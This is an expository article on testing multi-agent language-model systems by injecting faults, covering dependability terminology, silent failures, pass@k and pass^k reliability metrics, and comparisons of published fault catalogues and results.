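# Testing the reliability of multi-agent AI systems by injecting faults

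## What it means to inject a fault into a team of AI agents

Fault injection tests a system by deliberately introducing a fault and observing how the system responds. Engineers have used it on circuit boards, operating systems and large internet services, and since 2025 researchers have used it on multi-agent systems. A multi-agent system is a set of language-model agents with separate roles that exchange messages to complete one task. Each agent is a language model that a program calls in a loop. When the model outputs a request for a tool, such as a web browser or a calculator, the program runs the tool and includes the result in the next call. The loop ends when the model produces a message for another agent or a final answer.

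Teams of AI agents browse websites, write software and carry out office tasks. Ordinary problems can disrupt their work, such as a dropped connection, a tool that returns an old page, or an agent that leaves out a detail another agent needs. A fault-injection test shows whether the team detects such a problem, whether it repairs the damage, and whether the task still succeeds.

### A team of four agents

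Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, studied what happens when messages between agents arrive late, damaged or not at all, in more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks. They built their teams in AutoGen, a framework for programming agents that exchange messages. Their simplest team has four members. A Planner receives the task, for example to identify two book titles, and writes a request to a Worker. The Worker uses tools to look for the answer and returns evidence. A Verifier checks the evidence, and a Decision agent gives the final answer. The messages travel like this:

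task → Planner → Worker ⇄ tools; Worker → Verifier → Decision agent → answer

Four kinds of message occur along the path. The dispatch brings the task to the first agent. An action request tells an agent or a tool what to do, and an observation returns the tool's output. An evidence handoff carries results to the agent that will check them or decide on them. Each is a possible injection point, the place and moment in a run where the tester introduces the fault. Zhou and colleagues did not inject faults into the dispatch, because without it the agents may never start working together.

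A team's topology is the pattern of who sends messages to whom. The four-agent line above is a chain, and the evidence has only one route through it, by way of the Verifier. In the hierarchical version, a Supervisor does the work of the Planner, the Verifier and the Decision agent. It delegates the task to the Worker, checks the evidence the Worker returns, and decides. The evidence still has only one route, from the Worker to the Supervisor.

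A flat group has no supervisor, and its members can message several others directly. The "Flat" team in Zhou and colleagues' experiments is a limited example, since it keeps the whole chain and adds only one direct branch, from the Worker to the Decision agent. That branch carries a copy of the evidence from before the injection code runs, so damage to the evidence on its way to the Verifier doesn't affect the copy.

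### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering distinguishes between faults, errors and failures, which everyday speech treats as almost interchangeable. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state, whether hidden inside it or visible to its users, that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. A fault that has not yet produced an error is dormant, and an error that no signal has revealed is latent.

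One of Zhou and colleagues' runs, on a task involving the forum site Reddit, contains a fault, an error and a failure. The Worker sent its evidence to the Verifier, and the injection code removed three required fields from the message on the way. A field is a labelled item in a message, and could be, for example, the page on which the Worker found a book title. The removal of any one of the three fields is a fault. The rest of the message was still well formed, and the Verifier accepted it, although the rules of the test called for rejection. The error is that the team was then working with incomplete evidence that had passed its check. This error stayed latent, because the run's record shows no detection and no attempt at repair. The failure is that the run ended without meeting the task's success criterion.

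The answer in that run was correct, but the run failed because the criterion also required the delivered evidence to support the answer. A tester who compared only the answer with the expected string would have counted the run as a success. Whether a system has failed depends on what it was supposed to deliver, and Avižienis and colleagues concede that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

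When one component fails, its failure is a fault for any component that depends on it. If the Worker's own model had left the field out, the omission would have been a failure of the Worker and an external fault for the Verifier. In an injection experiment, the tester knows where the problem started because they put the fault there.

Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons why many errors never turn into failures. The system may contain redundancy, intentional or not, or the damaged part of the state may go unused or be overwritten before it matters. In the four-agent team, for example, a direct branch can supply the evidence that the Verifier's copy lacks, and a Worker still browsing may load the same page again. Of the runs in which Zhou and colleagues traced a harmful effect of the fault further down the workflow, 1,457 (10.3%) still succeeded.

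The term "silent failure" has changed meaning. Avižienis and colleagues use it for a failure in which the system delivers nothing at all. In the work on agents, it means a run that continues after a fault with no error signal and then fails, known in the older vocabulary as an unsignaled failure. The newer meaning is the relevant one for teams of agents.

### Making rare faults frequent

Waiting for faults to occur in normal use is a poor way to test a system. Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer (1997) explained in *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* that failures in a large, complex system are particularly hard to recreate, and that field conditions vary so widely that they cast doubt on the statistics. Some faults also depend on exact timing, or would do harm in a live system.

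Suppose the link between the Worker and the Verifier loses evidence in one run out of 10,000. A tester would need about a million ordinary runs to see a hundred losses, and couldn't choose which tasks they affected. By injecting the fault, the tester can produce a hundred losses in a hundred runs, all on that link and on chosen tasks. The tester can then repeat the same loss after changing the team.

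What this buys is one factor of a product:

P(fault and failure) = P(fault) × P(failure | fault)

Injection estimates the second factor, the probability that a run fails given that the fault has occurred. If half of the runs with lost evidence fail, one run in 20,000 in the example would both lose evidence and fail, but the rate of loss, one run in 10,000, has to come from another source. Hsueh and colleagues likewise noted that injecting faults into hardware does not provide measures such as the mean time between failures. The proper use of injection is to find weak points and to measure the coverage of a protection, which Avižienis and colleagues define as the probability that the protection works, given that the fault or error has occurred.

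### From circuit boards to agents

Fault injection began with hardware in the 1970s, when engineers shorted connections on circuit boards and watched the effect. By the time of Hsueh and colleagues' survey, they could also force currents through a chip's pins or expose the chip to heavy-ion radiation, which flipped bits at random places inside it. Radiation reached places that the pins did not, but without the good control over the fault's time and place that the pins gave. Messaline, a French tool that researchers used on a railway control system, had a sensor at every injection point that detected whether the fault had become active and produced an error.

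Injecting faults through software was cheaper because it needed no special equipment. A program could imitate a hardware fault by overwriting a register or a memory cell. Experiments with one such tool, Ferrari, found that many faults in system libraries and input-output routines went undetected because the computer seldom ran those routines. Other work injects software faults, or bugs. Natella, Cotroneo and Madeira (2016), in *Assessing Dependability with Software Fault Injection*, describe the aim of this work as anticipating the worst that faulty software can cause.

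Internet companies applied the idea to live systems. *The Netflix Simian Army* (Netflix, 2011) described Chaos Monkey, a tool that switched off the company's servers at random during working hours, while engineers stood by. The article compared this to puncturing a car tyre in the driveway every Sunday to check that the spare is inflated and that the driver still remembers how to fit it. Related tools added artificial delays or simulated the loss of a whole data-centre zone.

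*Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) turned the practice into an experimental procedure. The engineer picks a measure of normal operation, which at Netflix was the number of video streams that users start per second. The engineer then predicts, for example, that this number will hold steady if the service that remembers where a viewer stopped watching fails. To test the prediction, the engineer makes that service fail for a small group of users and compares them with an untouched control group. Agent researchers use clean runs as the control group, which pass through the same injection code with nothing changed.

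In *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling*, Zhang, Morin and colleagues (2018) distinguish chaos engineering from traditional fault injection mainly by where the experiment happens. Traditional fault injection happens offline, while chaos engineering works on the production system, at its real size and with real inputs, and accepts some risk of corrupted data, annoyed users and financial loss. Testing agents on benchmark tasks is also done offline, so by this standard it is traditional fault injection, even if the test has "chaos" in its name.

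The first proposals for injecting faults into AI agents appeared in 2025. *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, 2025) is a doctoral research plan for multi-agent systems and has no test results yet. *ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) reports experiments, but only on one tool-using agent with five small tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill. Its injector sat between the agent and its tools and made a tool unreachable, slow or unresponsive, or made it return wrong results.

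*ReliabilityBench* (2026) applied configurable sets of production-like faults to tool-using agents, and *SSCBench* (2026) examined 1,191 faulted runs of such agents to find out when a test result supports the claim that testers draw from it. Those two studies and Iannillo's concern how the Worker uses its tools more than messages within a team. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied teams, injecting 15 types of fault into three multi-agent designs. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presented a tool that injects faults into messages between agents, calls to the model and calls to tools. The tool also stores a trace of each run, which is the ordered record of messages, tool calls and results, but users have to compare the traces themselves.

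### Why free-text messages hide faults

Ordinary network software has long defended against damaged or lost messages. Checksums detect altered bits, timers detect missing replies, and the sender resends lost data. These defences also protect agents. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted packets at the network level, they recorded no case of an agent accepting corrupted content.

However, the defences do not extend to the meaning of the text. Conventional distributed programs exchange data under rigid protocols, and their faults tend to surface as crashes, exceptions or timeouts that a monitoring program can catch. Agents, by contrast, coordinate largely in natural language. In one fault that Jia and colleagues injected, the instruction "Sort by revenue descending" becomes "Organize the data appropriately". Both are good English, so no exception occurs, and an agent that receives the second version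 can guess what was meant and carry on.

Zhou and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took 8,335 failed runs with complete records of detection and counted those that had gone on after the fault without an immediate sign of trouble:

| Injected fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the content missing | 76.2% |
| Content altered | 26.3% |
| Old message delivered again | 10.0% |
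| Action request lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence handoff lost, or past its deadline | 0% |

The overall share was 20.7%, but it depends on the chosen mix of faults, and missing content alone accounts for about 70% of the silent cases. The differences between the rows are more informative. When a message never arrives, the software can detect the gap in the workflow, but the work proceeds if a message arrives incomplete. It is less clear why altered content raised an alarm so much more often than missing content. Perhaps an altered statement can contradict something else in the conversation in a way that an omission cannot.

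A simple program could catch some of these faults. In the Reddit run, a check against a list of required fields would have found the gap. A false value in the right field would pass that check, and evidence from single agents suggests that an agent may not catch it either. Iannillo compared obviously garbled tool results with slightly wrong ones, such as a number shifted by a small amount. The agents mostly ignored the garbled results and solved the problem themselves, but they often passed on the slightly wrong ones with confidence.

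A second complication is that language models can produce different runs from the same input. Jia and colleagues point out that a slight distortion in a message can therefore lead to very different outcomes. Basiri and colleagues could rely on a measure that changes slowly and predictably over the day because it sums up the behaviour of many viewers. A single run of four agents is not predictable in this way, so the tester has to repeat the run to get a stable measure.

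### Accidents and attacks

The faults discussed here are accidental. Avižienis and colleagues call a malicious fault from outside an attack, and attacks have their own literature; when Iannillo began his work, most robustness tests of language models concerned hostile prompts. Accidental faults and attacks can look the same in a trace, since a false tool result may come from an outdated cache or from an intruder. But an intruder, unlike an outdated cache, looks for the wording most likely to deceive and tries again after failing, so a team that copes well with accidental faults may still be easy to attack.

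Accidents include mistakes by the people who build and use the system. Jia and colleagues, for instance, inject a badly written role description that makes one agent both the developer and the tester of a program.

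## Why accuracy from a single run cannot show reliability

Most benchmark scores for AI agents come from giving the agent each task once and counting the successes. This estimates pass@1, the probability that one attempt at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. As a measure of reliability, the estimate is noisy, because the same agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Benchmark runs also seldom contain faults, so the agent's ability to recover from them hardly affects the score. Repeating the runs reduces the noise, but runs without faults cannot show whether the agent would recover from one.

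The measurements below come from single agents that use tools. A team of agents makes more model calls per task, so its runs have more places to diverge. There is little reason to expect steadier scores from teams.

### How much a score varies between runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems reported in open-source software. The agent edits the code, and automated tests check whether the problem is solved. The experiment combined three models, two scaffolds (the programs that call the model and run its tools) and two randomness settings, for a total of 12 set-ups and 60,000 single-task runs.

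Within each set-up, the highest of the ten scores was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points above the lowest. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, averaged 31.4% in one scaffold, but its individual scores ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. A developer who tested this agent once before a change and once after could see a three-point gain even if the change had done nothing. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that reported improvements of two or three points may be noise of this kind.

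Repeated runs still differed when the models were set to choose their words without randomness. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each one. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, which should in theory make repeated runs identical. Yet Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model, scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2% in one scaffold at temperature 0. Lowering the temperature to 0 did not reduce the standard deviation of the scores in any of the six pairings of model and scaffold, and it increased it in four. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's accuracy by 11 points in one scaffold.

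Part of the remaining variation comes from the computers that run the model. Rounding errors depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers, and that order can change with the other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding error can determine which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

In one pair of runs at temperature 0, for example, Qwen3-32B tried to add a feature to Django, a framework for building websites. Its first 93 tokens were the same both times. It then planned to search for a particular piece of code in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and inserted the new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

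In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer. Besides setting the temperature to 0, they ran the models with a method that gives the same result whatever else the server is processing. The share of tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts rose for two models, from 12.5% to 18.0% and from 15.2% to 20.5%, but fell for a third, from 22.2% to 16.6%. For all three models, this share was still clearly lower than the average score for a single attempt, presumably because the desktop does not respond in exactly the same way each time.

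### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Repeated runs give a more precise average and also show whether a system fails the same tasks each time. Suppose systems A and B both score 80% on a benchmark of 500 tasks. System A always solves the same 400 tasks and always fails the other 100, while system B has an 80% chance of success on every task. One run of either system yields about 400 successes and 100 failures, so a single run can't distinguish them. In a second run, system A fails the same 100 tasks again, while system B fails about 100 tasks, only about 20 of which it also failed the first time.

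The difference can be measured with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. Both are averaged over tasks.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds (pass@1) | 80% | 80% |
| At least one of five succeeds (pass@5) | 80% | 99.97% |
| All five succeed (pass^5) | 80% | 33% |

The figures for system B are 1 − 0.2⁵ and 0.8⁵. System B's score also varies from run to run, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points on 500 tasks and 4 points on 100 tasks, while system A's score never changes.

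System A is easier to manage, because its developers can find the 100 tasks it fails, then fix the cause or send those tasks to a person. System B may be better where a trustworthy check is easy to run, since it can try again until its answer passes. Programmers often have such a check in automated tests, and pass@k was already the usual measure for code generation when Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed pass^k for customer service. There, a system gets one attempt at each refund request and should give customers with the same claim the same answer.

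The agents in that benchmark changed orders and flight bookings in a database while talking to a customer played by another language model. An attempt succeeded if the final database matched the one correct outcome and the agent's replies contained the required information. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, solved about 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

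To estimate either measure, the tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. Yao and colleagues give these formulas:

pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

pass^k = average over tasks of [C(c, k) / C(n, k)]

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is zero if b is larger than a. The fraction in the second formula is the share of possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. For a task with eight successes in ten attempts, there are 252 groups of five, and 56 of them contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^5 is 22%. The estimate of pass@5 is 100%, because with only two failures, every group of five contains a success. Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power overestimates pass^5 on average, and in this example it would give 33%.

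The formulas need at least k attempts per task. A tester with one attempt per task can therefore estimate pass@1 and nothing else.

Bjarnason and colleagues gave DeepSWE-preview, running in the R2E-Gym scaffold, ten attempts at each task. Its pass@1 was 34.4%, its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%. Its pass^5 would also have been 34.4% if, like system A, it always solved the same tasks and never the others, and about 0.5% (0.344⁵) if, like system B, it had the same chance of solving every task. The actual figure was between these because the agent solved some tasks nearly every time and others only occasionally.

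A tester therefore cannot calculate pass^k from pass@1. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, point out that raising pass@1 to the power of k is correct only if all attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, and they found systematic violations of that assumption in their own data. Agents with similar accuracy can also differ in how their successes are spread across tasks. Devstral-2, another coding model, had a pass@1 of 35.4% in R2E-Gym at temperature 0, one point above DeepSWE-preview's 34.4%, but its score rose to 60.3% with five attempts.

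The gap is also wide for stronger agents. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that a desktop agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts and about 36% all ten times. Some of this inconsistency comes from vague instructions, which the agent may reasonably interpret differently each time. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to make the criteria for success explicit, the share of tasks the GPT-5 agent solved in three out of three attempts rose from 45.4% to 57.6%.

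### What clean runs leave out

A high pass^k on clean runs shows only that a system is consistent when nothing goes wrong. Ordinary accuracy reveals little about how the system copes with a fault, as a second example shows.

Suppose a sturdy team and a fragile team both succeed in 90% of clean runs. When a fault occurs, the sturdy team keeps 80% of its usual successes and the fragile team keeps 10%, so their success rates with a fault are 72% and 9%. In ordinary use, faults affect 2% of runs. Overall accuracy is then:

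sturdy team: 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 72% = 89.64%

fragile team: 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 9% = 88.38%

One team is eight times as likely as the other to survive a fault, but their overall scores differ by only 1.26 points. On a benchmark whose tools never fail, both teams would score 90%, and running it more times would not reveal the difference in how they handle faults.

How many ordinary runs would reveal the difference? Bjarnason and colleagues give a standard formula for the number of runs, n, that each system needs:

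n = 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ]²

Here Δ is the true difference between the systems and σ is the standard deviation of a single result. The constant 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power). They apply the formula to scores on a whole benchmark, but it also works for single runs that succeed or fail, where σ² = p(1 − p) and p is the average of the two success rates.

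| | Sturdy team | Fragile team | Runs needed per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults in 2% of runs | 89.64% | 88.38% | about 9,700 |
| Fault injected in every run | 72% | 9% | about 10 |

The formula is only a rough guide for samples as small as ten, and a real experiment needs more careful planning, but the two sample sizes differ by a factor of nearly a thousand. Only about 194 of the 9,700 ordinary runs contain a fault. In the remaining runs, roughly 9,500, the two teams differ only by chance, and that variation hides the difference between them in the runs with faults.

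A tester who could recognise the faulted runs in the records of normal use would need far fewer runs, since about 500 ordinary runs would contain ten faults. But the faults that cause silent failures are the hardest to recognise afterwards.

The figures of 72% and 9% exaggerate the practical difference if a reader forgets how rare the fault is. In a million runs with a fault rate of 2%, the fragile team fails 12,600 more times than the sturdy team. Those extra failures may be trivial for a team that summarises news but intolerable for one that issues payments.

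### Accuracy and reliability across 15 models

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy and reliability separately for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model worked as a single agent on two benchmarks. The first was the 165-question validation set of GAIA, whose questions call for web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The second was 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. They left out the rest because other researchers had found errors in them.

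Every agent attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. In further runs the agents received reworded instructions, tools with altered data formats, or tool faults from an injector. From all these runs Rabanser and colleagues computed twelve metrics in four groups:

- **Consistency** covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources.
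- **Robustness** is the share of its normal accuracy that an agent keeps under faults, altered formats or reworded instructions.
- **Predictability** concerns the agent's own estimate of its chance of having succeeded, and whether it matches the results.
- **Safety** covers how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm could follow.

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. Safety stays separate, because an average could conceal a rare disaster.

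One of the metrics, outcome consistency, is (2p − 1)² for a task with an observed success rate p. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails in all five. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Another metric, fault robustness, is accuracy with faults divided by accuracy without them, capped at 1. By this measure, the sturdy team above would score 0.8 and the fragile team 0.1.

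Over the 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench, where the agent works with a fixed set of tools, and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways and don't always use the same one. Most models scored near the maximum for fault robustness, but they differed widely in how well they handled reworded instructions.

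Some of the slow progress comes from how the reliability score is calculated. Robustness makes up a third of the score, and most models had little room left to improve on two of robustness's three parts. Some aspects of reliability may therefore have improved even though the overall score rose more slowly than accuracy. The study also used only one scaffold per benchmark, and Rabanser and colleagues note that other scaffolds could give different results.

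The group publishes its current results online in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. In late November 2026, the newest models listed were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Stronger models have appeared since, and the trend may not hold for them. The tracker also records corrections to two problems. The original formula for outcome consistency gave zero to every task with mixed results, and some agents could access the answers to GAIA questions, either in a file on the test computer or in copies on the web. The general pattern remained after both corrections. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

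GPT-5.2 solved 60.3% of the tasks on τ-bench and had an overall reliability of 0.81, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Its successor, GPT-5.5, solved 79.5% and had a reliability of 0.89, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Nearly two thirds of the gain in reliability came from predictability. Outcome consistency rose only from 0.795 to 0.829, although accuracy rose by 19 points. Both models scored 1.0, the maximum, for fault robustness.

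### Would higher accuracy be enough?

More accurate models will still need this extra testing unless their accuracy is perfect, because two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can fail in different ways, as systems A and B do. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would be reliable, since it is perfectly consistent by definition. But they argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that harder benchmarks will keep them from appearing perfect.

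For consistency, the objection is stronger than that reply suggests. If attempts at a task are independent, system B has the lowest pass^5 possible at its accuracy. This minimum is 33% at an accuracy of 80%, 59% at 90% and 95% at 99%. Agents must therefore become more consistent as accuracy rises, but only a very high accuracy guarantees long series of successes. At 99%, the minimum for a hundred successes in a row is 37%.

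Recovery from faults is different because accuracy on clean runs sets no lower limit on it. If the sturdy and fragile teams both reached 100% on clean runs, and each kept the same share of its successes under a fault as before, they would succeed in 80% and 10% of faulted runs, respectively. The gap between them would be wider. Perfect accuracy would guarantee recovery only if the runs used to measure it had included the faults.

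The tracker's data only weakly support the idea that more capable models recover better from faults. Such models may still do so in practice, since an agent that reasons well is more likely to notice an implausible tool result. The three least accurate agents, which solved between 17% and 28% of tasks, all had a fault robustness of 1.00, while two agents with accuracies of 46.7% and 52.8% had 0.81 and 0.88. The agent with 52.8% accuracy also had a lower overall reliability score (0.73) than one with 50.3% accuracy (0.80). The robustness ratios are less certain for the least accurate agents because they solved few tasks, but a tester could not predict fault robustness from accuracy using these figures.

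Accuracy on one set of tasks is also a poor guide to performance on longer ones. Khanal and colleagues tested ten open models in 23,392 single-agent runs, on tasks that would take a person from a few minutes to more than two hours. The models' ranking changed by several places between medium and very long tasks. In software engineering, a score that gives partial credit fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

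Fault injection may still find weaknesses, even though most agents in that study scored high for fault robustness, keeping nearly all their accuracy when tools failed. The faults included timeouts and error responses, which come with a signal that something is wrong, so an agent can try again or use another tool. A score near 1 for such faults doesn't show how a team copes with faults that give no signal, such as the missing content in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

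## Choosing which faults to inject

The result of a fault-injection test depends on which faults the tester chooses. Published catalogues list dozens of faults. Each catalogue covers a different part of an agent team, and all of them leave out failures that are common in ordinary runs.

### What defines a fault

A tester can inject a fault by altering an agent's prompt, the language model's reply, a tool's result or a message between agents. The fault may be obvious, like an error code or garbled text, or it may leave plausible content, like last week's price or a list missing its final entries.

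Faults also differ in how long they last. AgentChaos is a tool that alters the replies agents receive from their language model, and AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* lists four patterns. They have very different effects on an agent that tries again after an error:

| Pattern | Calls that fail | Example | Chance that the first three attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One | Brief network glitch | 0% |
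| Burst | The first three | Rate limit | 100% |
| Intermittent | Each with a probability of 30% | Unstable connection | 2.7% |
| Persistent | All | Expired access key | 100% |

A fourth attempt would get past the burst but not the persistent fault. The intermittent fault is unlikely to make any single request fail three times in a row, but in a run with 20 requests, there is a 42% chance that this happens to at least one of them.

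Duration matters for damaged content too, because a team of agents that notices the damage may request the content again. Zhou and colleagues corrupted the evidence in a chain of agents that could check it and fetch a fresh copy. All 18 runs succeeded when only the first delivery was corrupted, but none did when the later deliveries were corrupted as well. A tester who injects each fault only once would miss these failures.

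The tester can also combine faults. AgentChaos has eight "compound" configurations, such as a delay followed by an error, though one of the eight is not a true combination because it only slows the reply down. In its developers' tests, the compound configurations lowered pass@1 by up to 86 percentage points, compared with up to 62 points for persistent faults. A single fault in an early call lowered it by up to 84 points, so severe damage does not require a combination.

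A tester who injects two faults together also needs to run each fault alone to measure the effect of combining them. If each fault alone raises the failure rate by 10 percentage points and the pair raises it by 50, the extra 30 points come from the combination.

### Three catalogues and their origins

Jia and colleagues derived their 15 fault types from a review of evaluations, benchmarks and studies of particular failures. The first four categories below cover faults within one agent, and the last three cover faults in coordination between agents.

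| Category | Injected faults |
|---|---|
| Planning | A plan that no agent can carry out; a missing constraint |
| Memory | Deleted conversation history; history compressed too far |
| Reasoning | A false but plausible fact |
| Action | The wrong tool; a wrong value in a tool request; a malformed request |
| Configuration | Two conflicting roles for one agent; an order to trust another agent blindly |
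| Instruction | Contradictory requirements; vague requirements |
| Communication | A message returned to its sender; a message repeated many times; a message sent to unrelated agents |

AgentChaos adapts Avižienis and colleagues' classification of failures to the replies of a language model. Its faults are crashes (a server error or a timeout), omissions (an empty reply or one that breaks off at 30% of its length) and wrong values (garbled characters or the wrong format). Each of these six types can affect either the text of a reply or a request to use a tool, and can follow any of the four patterns of duration, which makes 48 configurations. Eight compound configurations and nine that vary the fault's position in the run bring the total to 65, so most of the catalogue consists of variations on the same six types.

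Zhou and colleagues extracted 57 descriptions of faults and effects from 31 communication standards, protocol specifications and earlier studies. They merged these into 43 candidates and ended with 29 categories. Two researchers classified the candidates independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.79 and 0.86, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

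Twenty of the 29 categories are disturbances in the network, such as packet loss, and two are consequences for the team. The other seven describe what the receiving agent sees:

- a message that arrives late
- a message that never arrives
- a message whose meaning has changed
- a message that is unreadable or incomplete
- a message that arrives more than once
- a message that is out of order or out of date
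- a message that breaks the expected structure

The three catalogues complement one another. Only Jia and colleagues include badly written instructions, only AgentChaos includes crashes of the model service, and only Zhou and colleagues include lost messages between agents.

Studies can also use the same name for different faults, which can make their results seem contradictory. Jia and colleagues' communication faults leave the text of a message intact and change only where it goes or how often it arrives. MetaGPT, a team that writes software in a fixed sequence of roles, kept more than 93% of its successes under these faults. Its program discards duplicates and passes each role only the messages meant for it. Zhou and colleagues' communication faults can remove or alter the content of a message, and 80.2% of the runs that received one failed.

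### How one disturbance becomes several symptoms

A tester could inject faults into the network and let them reach the agents. Zhou and colleagues tried this in 3,600 runs, recorded what the agents received, and found no symptom in 36.0% of the runs.

In the remaining runs, the same disturbance could produce different symptoms. A fixed delay reached the agents as a late message in 58.3% of runs and as a timeout in 41.7%. Irregular delays produced these two symptoms equally often. Conversely, a timeout could come from lost packets, irregular delays, a temporary split in the network, a reset connection or several other causes.

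Duplicated packets never led to duplicated messages, though the two faults sound alike, because the network software removes the extra copies. Messages were duplicated when a program sent its request again. An agent that places orders might then place the same order twice.

To test how agents handle a late message, a tester should delay the message itself, because delaying packets would produce an uncontrolled mixture of late messages and timeouts. Testers can use network-level injection to check whether the software beneath the agents protects them from network faults.

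### Which faults do the most damage

AgentChaos tested four teams of agents and one single agent on programming, mathematics and general-knowledge tasks. Truncated replies lowered pass@1 more than any other basic fault. Server errors and timeouts did less harm because the systems detected them and retried, whereas a truncated or empty reply could pass to the next agent as if it were complete. Truncation was also the hardest fault to diagnose afterwards, and existing methods identified it correctly in only 4.3% of cases.

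The tool's documentation calls wrong values the most dangerous faults in practice, but the results don't support this for garbled characters, which the catalogue counts as wrong values. They were the only fault in the text of replies that lowered the score by less than seven points. Garbled characters are easy to see, and a model can often work out the original text. How complete and plausible a reply looks seems to be a better guide to harm than the fault's category.

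Evidence from single agents points the same way. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, gave five agent set-ups 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 fault types. Four of the types are attacks. The other eight are accidental:

| Tool errors | Mean passes out of 10 | Bad data | Mean passes out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 8.6 | Outdated data | 5.0 |
| Error response | 9.4 | Contradictory data | 5.2 |
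| Permission denied | 8.8 | Answer to a different question | 4.6 |
| Changed data format | 10.0 | Empty result without an error | 4.2 |

In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, labelled with its year. Three of the five set-ups presented the old figure as current, and the other two gave about 1.43 billion for 2024.

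The gap between the two halves of the table may partly reflect how Mazumder and Lia built the test. They wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves, while most of the tool-error scenarios came from an existing benchmark. They advise readers to treat the findings as a hypothesis. The pass criteria also differ. An agent passes a tool-error scenario if it reports the error and doesn't invent a result, even if it never completes the task.

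Visible faults can do serious damage if they last. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) tested single agents with a mix of faults, of which 71.2% were explicit errors and 91.3% were permanent. Another language model scored how well the agents completed their tasks, and the average score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. An agent that reports a broken tool would pass AgentCheck's test, but the user would still not have an answer.

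In Jia and colleagues' experiments, the most damaging faults were in the prompts. When one agent was told to trust another unconditionally, MetaGPT failed all the tasks it had previously solved. With contradictory or vague instructions, it still solved at most 13.7% of them. It still solved more than 90% of these tasks when a tool request had a wrong value or a malformed structure, because the tool's error message prompted a correction.

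These comparisons are somewhat uneven because a prompt fault lasts for the whole run, while a malformed request affects one step. A contradictory instruction also changes the task. If a user asks for a 10% discount on orders over $100 and also says that no discount may exceed $5, no program can fully satisfy both. A team of agents may respond sensibly and still fail the tests written for the original task.

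### The same fault on different tasks

No ranking of faults holds for all tasks. Zhou and colleagues compared altered content with missing content in their "Flat" team, where the final agent also receives an undamaged copy of the evidence through a direct branch. The failure rates were:

| Tasks | Content altered | Content missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping on a website | 99.6% | 53.0% |
| Finding information on Reddit | 66.7% | 97.7% |
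| Office work (TheAgentCompany) | 33.3% | 100.0% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench) | 3.1% | 100.0% |

A tester who used only the shopping tasks would conclude that altered content is the greater danger, but one who used only software repairs would conclude the opposite.

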